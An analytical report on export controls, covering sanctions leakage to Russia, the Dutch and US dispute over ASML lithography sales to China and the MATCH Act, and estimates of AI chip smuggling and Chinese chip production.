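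China has reasons beyond its friendship with Russia to stay out of the sanctions. According to Chowdhry and colleagues, the political scientist Bryan Early found in a 2012 study of 96 episodes of American sanctions that third countries tended to cooperate when the sanctions cost them little and to help the target evade them when the cost was high. Chinese sellers charging Russia four times their usual price would lose far more by joining the sanctions now than they would have in February 2022. Secondary sanctions are meant to make staying out expensive too.

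Unequal costs can also strain a coalition, as they did in the pipeline dispute. Chowdhry and colleagues calculate that members would have needed to transfer $4.9 billion among themselves to equalise their losses from the 2014 sanctions. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia would have been among the main recipients. The United States would have been the largest contributor across the Russian and Iranian cases combined. Hinz suggested in a press release carried by idw that such payments could make coalitions more durable.

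### Why ordinary chips leak

Russia needs few chips compared with the market as a whole. Even before the war, it bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of listed goods, while China bought so much that re-exports to Russia would not show up in the totals. In the shortfall formula, D is small relative to Q, the output of dissenting suppliers, so even a tiny rate of diversion makes R large enough to matter.

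The products are also hard to trace. Manufacturers sell standard chips through distributors, who resell them to makers of cars, appliances and toys. Hilgenstock and colleagues point out that a company has little incentive to investigate its customers' customers, and that small electronics fit in simple packages. A shell company in Hong Kong can place an order that looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and if the authorities close the company, its owners can open another.

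A large AI cluster is hard to hide because it draws so much power, whereas a weapons factory can use a handful of older chips in each missile. But smugglers have reportedly moved AI chips in orders worth more than $100 million, according to *From Reaction to Strategy*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS. The essay notes far less evidence that ASML's EUV chipmaking machines are smuggled. ASML sold only 53 of them in 2023, and each one travels in 250 crates and needs extensive support after delivery.

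Even bulky goods reach Russia if suppliers are free to sell them. Coalition companies made 97.8% of the computer-controlled machine tools that Russia imported from the most important producers in the first ten months of 2023. Yet Russia's monthly imports of these machines were 88% higher than before the invasion, and Taiwanese companies accounted for most of the increase. The EU extended its ban to more of these machines only in December 2023, and in January 2024 Bilousova and colleagues were still urging South Korea to impose comprehensive restrictions. Machine tools and their parts later became the only tier of the list in which Russia's imports rose over the whole period. Chinese suppliers charged a premium of nearly 300% for them in 2025.

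### Whether higher costs count as success

Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that it is unreasonable to expect a partial coalition to stop a country from importing, except for a few especially sensitive goods. They think the real purpose is to make imports harder to get and more expensive, just as Europeans had to pay more for gas from elsewhere after losing Russian supplies. By this standard, the controls have had some success. *Trade sanctions* estimates that output fell by 14% at Russian firms that had relied on imports the coalition later restricted. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, also finds that sanctions have raised Russia's costs, but says that sanctions cannot replace financial and material support for Ukraine.

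Hilgenstock and colleagues apply a stricter test, because controls meant to affect a war have to work quickly. A delay of several months helps Ukraine only if Russia makes fewer weapons in the meantime or afterwards. The Ukrainian government estimates that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 a month by the end of 2023. The controls did not stop production from growing, though Russia might have made even more without them. Ribakova (2024), one of the KSE researchers, warned the US Senate that future controls will lose credibility if companies learn that governments cannot enforce them.

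The stricter test is the better one for missiles, since chips are only a small part of a missile's cost. If the price of chips quadrupled, a hypothetical $1 million missile containing $10,000 worth of imported chips would cost 3% more, which is unlikely to change how many a government at war orders. An AI developer spends a much larger part of its budget on chips. At four times the normal price, the same chip budget would buy only a quarter of the computing power.

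## Chipmaking machines for China and the Dutch objection

Russia could buy ordinary chips through thousands of resellers, but a Chinese company that wants an advanced lithography machine has far fewer options. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It also dominates sales of immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV machine, which print finer circuits by shining light through a layer of water. Japan's Nikon is the only other significant supplier of them, so the Dutch government largely decides how much lithography equipment China can import. It keeps ASML's best machines out of China but licenses the sale of some older ones. The United States wants those sales to stop too, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law intended to force an end to them.

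### How the controls grew from 2019 to 2024

The Dutch restrictions began with an EUV machine that a Chinese customer had ordered. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the act. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse, and the machine never shipped. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

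In October 2022 the United States restricted equipment sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, these were processors below the 14–16-nanometre generation, working memory below 18 nanometres, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. (Fewer nanometres means a more advanced chip.) Americans also needed a licence to support work at those factories. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell the factories machines that fell outside US law.

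Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newest immersion machines in September. The Dutch had announced their plan in March, which gave Chinese buyers six months' notice.

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced chip factories. Its rule did not apply if the exporting country had its own control. The Netherlands adopted one in September 2024, and ASML told shareholders that it would now get export licences for the two models from the Dutch government. Amuse on X presents this as proof that negotiation brings allies into line. It supports the case for the new law at least as well, because the Dutch acted only after Washington had claimed authority over the machines.

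### What China bought in the gaps

Chinese companies bought heavily while they still could. The table shows China's share of ASML's business. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites the company's annual report for the 2025 figure, and the other figures come from Hindustan Times.

| Period | China's share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | equipment sales |
| 2024 | 40% | equipment sales |
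| 2025 | 29.1% | all sales, including servicing |
| January–September 2026 | 19% | all revenue |

Some press reports put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 33%, which is probably its share of machine sales alone. ASML had €32.7 billion in sales, of which €8.19 billion came from servicing and upgrades, so machines brought in about €24.5 billion. 33% of that is about €8.1 billion. Total sales to China were €9.52 billion, which would leave about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades there.

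A US House Select Committee investigation in 2025 covered five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Their sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to Amuse on X. The increase came after the American controls began. The total includes American companies' own legal sales and equipment for older types of chips, so it doesn't measure backfilling. But it does show that the three governments' controls, each with different limits, left a great deal of equipment on sale.

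Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* gives almost the same figure, 343 machines from ASML by the start of 2026. If these counts are right, China acquired more than 170 machines in about two years, and over half of its stock arrived after the 2023 Dutch controls took effect.

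The chipmaker SMIC has used its DUV machines to make processors that would normally require EUV. It prints one layer of a circuit in several passes, each adding part of the pattern, a method called multiple patterning. This takes longer, and small errors in alignment ruin many chips. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC therefore has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. If each layer also needs three passes instead of one, a machine produces a sixth as many working chips as it otherwise would.

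Multiple patterning also has a limit. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present machines. The EUV ban has therefore worked as a chokepoint restriction should, by keeping China at an older generation of chips and making each chip expensive. But because suppliers still sell it DUV machines, China has been able to respond by making more chips of that generation.

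### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

American export law applies to goods in the United States, to American goods anywhere, and sometimes to goods that a foreign company makes abroad. A hypothetical immersion machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands and sells for $60 million contains $6 million worth of American parts that would need a licence if shipped to China separately.

The minimum-US-content rule (officially the *de minimis* rule) compares the value of a machine's controlled American parts with the machine's price. Here they make up 10%. The normal threshold for China is 25%, so the machine falls outside American law, as the EUV machine did in 2019. If the United States lowers the threshold to zero for this type of machine, a single controlled American part brings the whole machine under its rules.

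Under the foreign direct product rule, by contrast, the value of the parts doesn't matter. The rule can apply if the manufacturer made the machine directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. The rule must also cover the type of machine and its destination. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies. The hypothetical machine would therefore still need only a Dutch licence.

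The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would withdraw this special treatment from allies that refuse to match American controls. It also counts a machine as having American involvement if it has any US content above 0% or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. American design software and tools are so common in the chip industry that almost any machine with electronic controls would qualify, even if none of its parts came from the United States.

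The United States can fine ASML or cut it off from American suppliers and customers, although it cannot physically stop shipments from the Netherlands. It can also withhold parts. ASML's deep ultraviolet light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, and the bill would allow the Commerce Department to restrict what ASML does with essential components instead of claiming authority over the finished machine. The United States had similar leverage over European compressor makers in 1982 because they relied on General Electric's rotors.

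### Why servicing could matter sooner than sales

A ban on new machines would only slow the expansion of Chinese factories, and the slowdown might not start for some time. CXMT and YMTC, China's leading makers of working memory and flash memory respectively, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

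A ban on servicing would affect machines already in use. Suppose Chinese factories run 340 machines, and losing ASML's engineers cuts output per machine by 10%. The factories then lose the output of 34 machines, even if their stockpiles fully protect them from the ban on new sales. In the shortfall formula, a servicing ban can lower both Q, Chinese output, and its growth rate.

How quickly the machines would deteriorate without ASML's maintenance is uncertain. IO+ reports that yields would fall within 12–18 months but gives no evidence for that estimate. Some decline is plausible. According to VietTimes, multiple patterning wears machines out faster and lets small errors accumulate, so they need regular inspection and new parts. Yields of the most advanced chips would fall first because those chips need the most exact alignment between passes. A machine that could no longer make AI processors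 might still be good enough for car chips.

Chinese chipmakers have fared differently after losing American support. The memory maker Fujian Jinhua largely stopped production in 2019, within months of losing its American suppliers, but its factory was new and still needed their help to get started. YMTC, an established producer, kept making chips after American toolmakers withdrew their engineers following the October 2022 rules. YMTC is more comparable to today's factories, but it still had ASML's support for its lithography machines. Neither case shows how long those machines would run without the manufacturer's support.

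Chinese factories could also prepare for a servicing ban by storing spare parts or taking them from idle machines. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter lithography. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. China would then lose some production, but its own lithography industry would gain experienced engineers and machines to learn from.

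ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. These figures are too large to represent servicing alone, because Chinese servicing in 2025 is estimated at €1.4 billion, about 4% of ASML's total sales. They probably include new machines that Chinese customers could no longer buy, or would no longer want without support.

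### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate in April 2026. The Senate bill covers all immersion machines and several etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. It also covers other equipment for which China has no adequate substitute. A Chinese substitute counts as adequate only if China can make enough to meet 75% of demand from China and the other restricted countries, and if advanced chipmakers elsewhere are at least as willing to use it as the market leader's tool.

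Some of the bill's restrictions apply to all of China and others only to "covered facilities". These include every Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips and all facilities belonging to Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker, even those that make older chips. Affiliates and joint-venture partners count too. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying machines for an older factory and later moving them to an advanced one. The countrywide ban exempts existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as Samsung and SK hynix.

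American diplomats would first try to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to match these controls. The table compares the Senate bill with the version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
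| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| What triggers US controls | Officials certify that an ally has not matched them, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that every ally has matched them |
| Expiry date | none | five years after enactment |

If an ally refuses, the Commerce Department must apply the countrywide ban to machines from that ally, prohibit sales to the covered facilities, and require an American licence for servicing there. The House version is slower than the Senate bill but harder to avoid, because it does not require the administration to certify that delay would harm national security. Under the Senate bill, Commerce must act against an ally only if the administration makes that certification. An administration that did not want a confrontation could decline to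 make it, though it would miss a legal deadline by doing so.

Both versions also tighten controls on American equipment by the first deadline, even if no ally has agreed to match them. American toolmakers could therefore lose sales before the restrictions apply to their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

Either timetable would give China time to stockpile more machines. China added at least 85 DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it could buy another 35 in 150 days, 56 in 240 days or 70 in 300 days. These estimates may be too high because China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. Both versions allow an extension only if officials explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

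Congress planned to attach the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill, which has passed every year for the last half century. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that House and Senate leaders had approved the plan and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, had agreed. She cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Congress had not yet published or voted on the final text.

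According to the sources, earlier provisions would have barred ASML and others from servicing restricted machines, whereas the agreed version would let them apply for American permission. The change makes little difference if officials refuse nearly all applications, but if they approve routine repairs, it removes the restriction most likely to reduce Chinese output in the law's first few years.

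### The case for forcing the allies

Supporters of the bill argue that American controls are pointless when an ally sells the same product. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says the bill would close "the allied gap". Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, complains that American toolmakers are losing Chinese customers to allied competitors. This is the usual objection to backfilling, and it is stronger for chipmaking machines than for grain or standard chips because so few countries can supply the machines. If the Netherlands and Japan fully joined the controls, China would have almost nowhere else to buy an immersion machine.

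A legal deadline may also make the American threat more believable. Accepting costs at home may do the same, as Lisa Martin argued in her research on sanctions. The MATCH Act would impose such costs, since the American toolmaker Applied Materials gets an even larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does.

American critics answer that a fixed deadline makes a good bargain harder to reach. Amuse on X imagines the Dutch offering to stop servicing the best machines at several advanced factories immediately, in return for continued sales to some older factories. The president might prefer that to a broader ban that takes years to work, but the law could stop him from accepting it. The House version expressly forbids officials from using the extension to settle for weaker allied controls. Three American industry associations also urged Senate leaders in October to reconsider the defence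 bill's export controls, warning that technical definitions in law quickly become outdated.

The White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. That is difficult for lithography, because multiple patterning allows the same machine to make both advanced and older chips. But a broad ban would hurt customers outside the AI industry. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and household electronics use in large numbers, and Hindustan Times warns that without new machines China could not expand production. A ban would also restrict the supply of older memory chips when memory prices are already soaring.

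### The Dutch objection and its European support

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision for it. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country is responsible for its own national security and export controls, and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The government says it shares the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but it prefers to decide case by case which machines to license.

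Despite this disagreement, Dutch Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June 2026 to sign a declaration joining Pax Silica, a US-led group of allies that coordinates AI supply chains. On the same trip, Reuters reported, he warned that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable. Japan and South Korea are also members, and Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing. The Dutch case shows that a country can join without agreeing to match American export controls.

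By November the Dutch were openly campaigning against the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that they were focused on stopping it from passing (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sjoerdsma says that if it passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

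Germany has also objected. Its companies have a direct interest, since Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. His trade minister said all EU instruments remained available, but that France would not "react impulsively". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that he had conveyed the bloc's "serious concerns" to his American counterpart.

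Šefčovič added that "there is no leakage" under Europe's export controls. He could be right about diversion, since a lithography machine is large, needs expert installation and is easy for its manufacturer to track. But Washington objects to the sales ASML makes to China with Dutch permission, which better customs enforcement would not reduce.

European governments also have different priorities from Washington's. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted by Freedom Bunker, observes that their main security problem is Russia, and that the United States has seemed accommodating towards it. Giving up a large part of ASML's Chinese business to help Washington against China therefore looks like a bad deal to them. The sponsors of the US Senate bill offer little in return. The bill describes positive incentives as part of the best path to agreement but does not specify or fund any.

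Japan has similar commercial reasons to resist. The toolmaker Tokyo Electron depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does, and the MATCH Act would apply the same deadline to Japan. Nikon and Canon already need Japanese licences to export lithography machines to China, so Japan, like the Netherlands, is partly in the coalition. Japan's participation would matter even if the Dutch agreed to everything, because Chinese factories that could no longer buy immersion machines from ASML would have a strong reason to turn to Nikon and could pay well above the usual price.

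### How soon China could replace the machines

Dassen and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, both argued in the autumn of 2026 that further restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. ASML has an obvious interest in keeping its Chinese customers, but Chinese toolmakers have gained market share under the existing controls. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools grew from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

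The controls probably explain only part of that growth, since China was already subsidising its toolmakers before 2022. The growth also happened while Chinese factories were buying many foreign machines, often because the local ones were not good enough. A complete ban would force those factories to help local suppliers improve. It would also reduce the Chinese revenue that helps ASML and other foreign toolmakers pay for research.

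Lithography is far behind the average. VietTimes reports that China produces about five DUV machines a year, compared with the 85 or more it was recently importing. If the coalition withheld all of those imports, Chinese production would replace at most 6% of them at first, and less after allowing for quality. Production would reach 85 a year in about four years if it doubled annually, or in seven if it grew by 50% a year. Both estimates are optimistic for China because they assume that its needs stay constant and that its machines become as good as ASML's.

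The quality gap is wider for EUV. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Chinese companies have meanwhile got more out of foreign DUV machines. SMIC used multiple patterning to make a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, and CXMT began mass production of a fifth generation of DRAM by a similar method in September 2026, according to VietTimes.

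The MATCH Act partly addresses ASML's warning. It also covers Chinese toolmakers' own facilities, which would lose access to American and allied components as well as finished machines. This could slow China's efforts to replace ASML's machines with its own, which a ban on those machines would otherwise encourage. It would work only if Chinese firms cannot quickly make the lasers, optics and other components themselves, and their very low output of DUV machines suggests that some of these remain difficult to make.

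### China's threats and rare earths

China's Ministry of Commerce warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law, and the foreign ministry repeated the threat in November, according to Global Times. China's most powerful option for retaliating against limits on chipmaking machines is to restrict rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. China refines most of the world's supply.

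China used this leverage successfully in 2025, just after the United States extended its controls to companies affiliated with blacklisted Chinese firms. Trump agreed to suspend the extended controls for a year, and Beijing in turn suspended new rare-earth controls and issued general licences for several important minerals. It also restored exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose older chips are essential to carmakers.

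The MATCH Act would restrict affiliates too, and a president could not suspend an act of Congress as easily as a Commerce Department rule. Amuse on X considers this a defect because it removes something Trump could trade for minerals. It is an advantage for anyone who wants the controls to last, but it would also leave the United States with fewer ways to end a rare-earth embargo quickly. The Netherlands and Japan could suffer from that embargo without having chosen the policy that caused it.

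China could also retaliate directly against ASML. IO+ notes that complying with an American servicing ban might expose the company to penalties under China's blocking rules, which are meant to stop firms from obeying foreign sanctions on Chinese companies. If the Dutch government also told ASML to honour its contracts, the company would be in much the same position as Dresser France in 1982, with the added problem that a large part of its revenue comes from the country under restriction.

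### Selling chips while stopping machines

Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the United States still lets certain advanced AI chips go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. "That doesn't add up," he said. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

A technical argument for restricting machines more strictly than chips is that a lithography machine can help make new chips for many years, while a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power. But this does little to resolve the complaint about fairness, because the Netherlands would give up sales that its own controls still permit while an American company kept some of its Chinese business.

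Congress has tried to reduce the contradiction by including two other measures in the same defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them. Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200s under its licences, but as Eastland describes it, the Overwatch Act's ban starts one generation above that chip. Even if all three measures pass, the Dutch could still object that Washington is free to license the H200 for China.

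## AI chips for China: smuggling, licensed sales and home production

Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many AI chips China can make, and separate American rules limit how many it can buy. Chinese companies have built up computing power by smuggling banned chips, buying permitted ones and using Chinese-made ones. At the end of 2025, China had AI computing power equal to roughly 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a seventh of the American total.

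### Rule changes since 2022

The table lists the main changes. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026), and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and covers more chips |
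| January 2025 | American controls on high-bandwidth memory take effect |
| April 2025 | The United States requires licences for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and Beijing later bans purchases |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |
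| March 2026 | American officials draft a rule to license AI chip exports worldwide |
| August 2026 | The first H200s reach ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | The United States tightens rules on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops its licensed sales to China |

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell legally in China. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, by the time the United States stopped the sales. Washington reversed the decision three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales so that China would restart shipments of rare earths, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. IFP, an American think tank, reported that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, apparently to promote Chinese-made chips.

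The H200's rated speed is six to seven times that of the H20. Under the January rule, Nvidia could ship China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and the sales could not reduce American supply. IFP pointed out that the rule gave no method for checking the second condition. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the licences, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

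By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing admitted the first H200s under its own import licences, but that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten buyers. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter.

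The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, the usual price range for an H100, that would buy 60,000 to 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in earlier quarters or not yet recorded the sales, but the figure may also be too high.

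Nvidia obeyed the rules but worked to loosen them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out helped their Chinese rivals. Nvidia also sought permission to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, which the administration never granted, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In 2025 it led the lobbying that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million opposing it.

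Nvidia announced that it had stopped licensed sales during an 11-day period in November 2026 when Huang was out of office, and did not explain why. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter. The Chinese sales were about 2% of that, so the decision cost Nvidia little.

### Estimates of smuggling

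The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of restricted AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the median estimate for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Campaigners often quote the 140,000 without the range.

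CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same chips, or chips they did not yet have.

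Epoch AI used two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legal supply chains outside China, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

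The combined range is narrower than either method's range because averaging two uncertain numbers tends to cancel their errors. This works best if the errors are independent, but they may not be, since some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling investigators and journalists miss. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 200,000 of those reached China and they represent 80% of all smuggling, the true total is 250,000. At a 25% detection rate it is 800,000, and at 10% it is 2 million. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

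Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company. They state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the chips did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI allows in its model for the possibility that none did.

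The other prosecutions are much smaller. One American case ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which Epoch AI counts as roughly 15,600 chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used just six months of government records to trace diverted chips and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the extent of diversion.

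Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, such as differences in how the two countries classify goods or record their origin.

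Smuggling appears to have increased when legal sales stopped. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. Stopping legal sales lets smugglers charge more, and Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But Blackwell chips, which Chinese buyers wanted more than the H20, also became widely available around then, so the ban may explain only part of the increase.

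### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to trace exported AI chips after their sale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chip, called pings.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a ping. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away but not closer. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip is not in Beijing, unless someone has extracted the key and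 is answering from somewhere else.

Pings would raise a smuggler's chance of being caught, but they wouldn't stop a diverted chip from working. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China or switched off, so someone would still have to visit the data centre. The law would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for confirmation. If Foster's account is accurate, the disagreement is over cost and the effect on sales, not feasibility.

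Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of pings. If the dates are predictable, a company can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The text also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement.

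CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies. This could catch diversion in transit, but location checks would still be useful after delivery, because a data centre could resell its chips.

The bill is in the same defence package as the MATCH Act and was still awaiting a vote in early December. In November the Trump administration had discussed the package's chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

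### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's largest AI chip designer and accounts for about 80% of the country's AI chip output by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents estimated for Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

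Early sales figures suggest Huawei could fall short of 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of the year. It would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. But older forecasts badly underestimated Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, has cited a capacity of only 200,000 chips a year.

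Yield is one limit on production. Engineers often estimate it with the formula

share of working dies = e^(−A × d),

where a die is a single piece of silicon, A is its area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. If 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same defect rate gives a yield of only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres. Its successor, the 950, uses two of about 400. By the same formula, this raises the yield from 18% to 35%, close to the 40% that industry insiders have reported for SMIC. The drawback is that each chip has less silicon for calculations. By rated speed, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

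Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI estimated how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support.

| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
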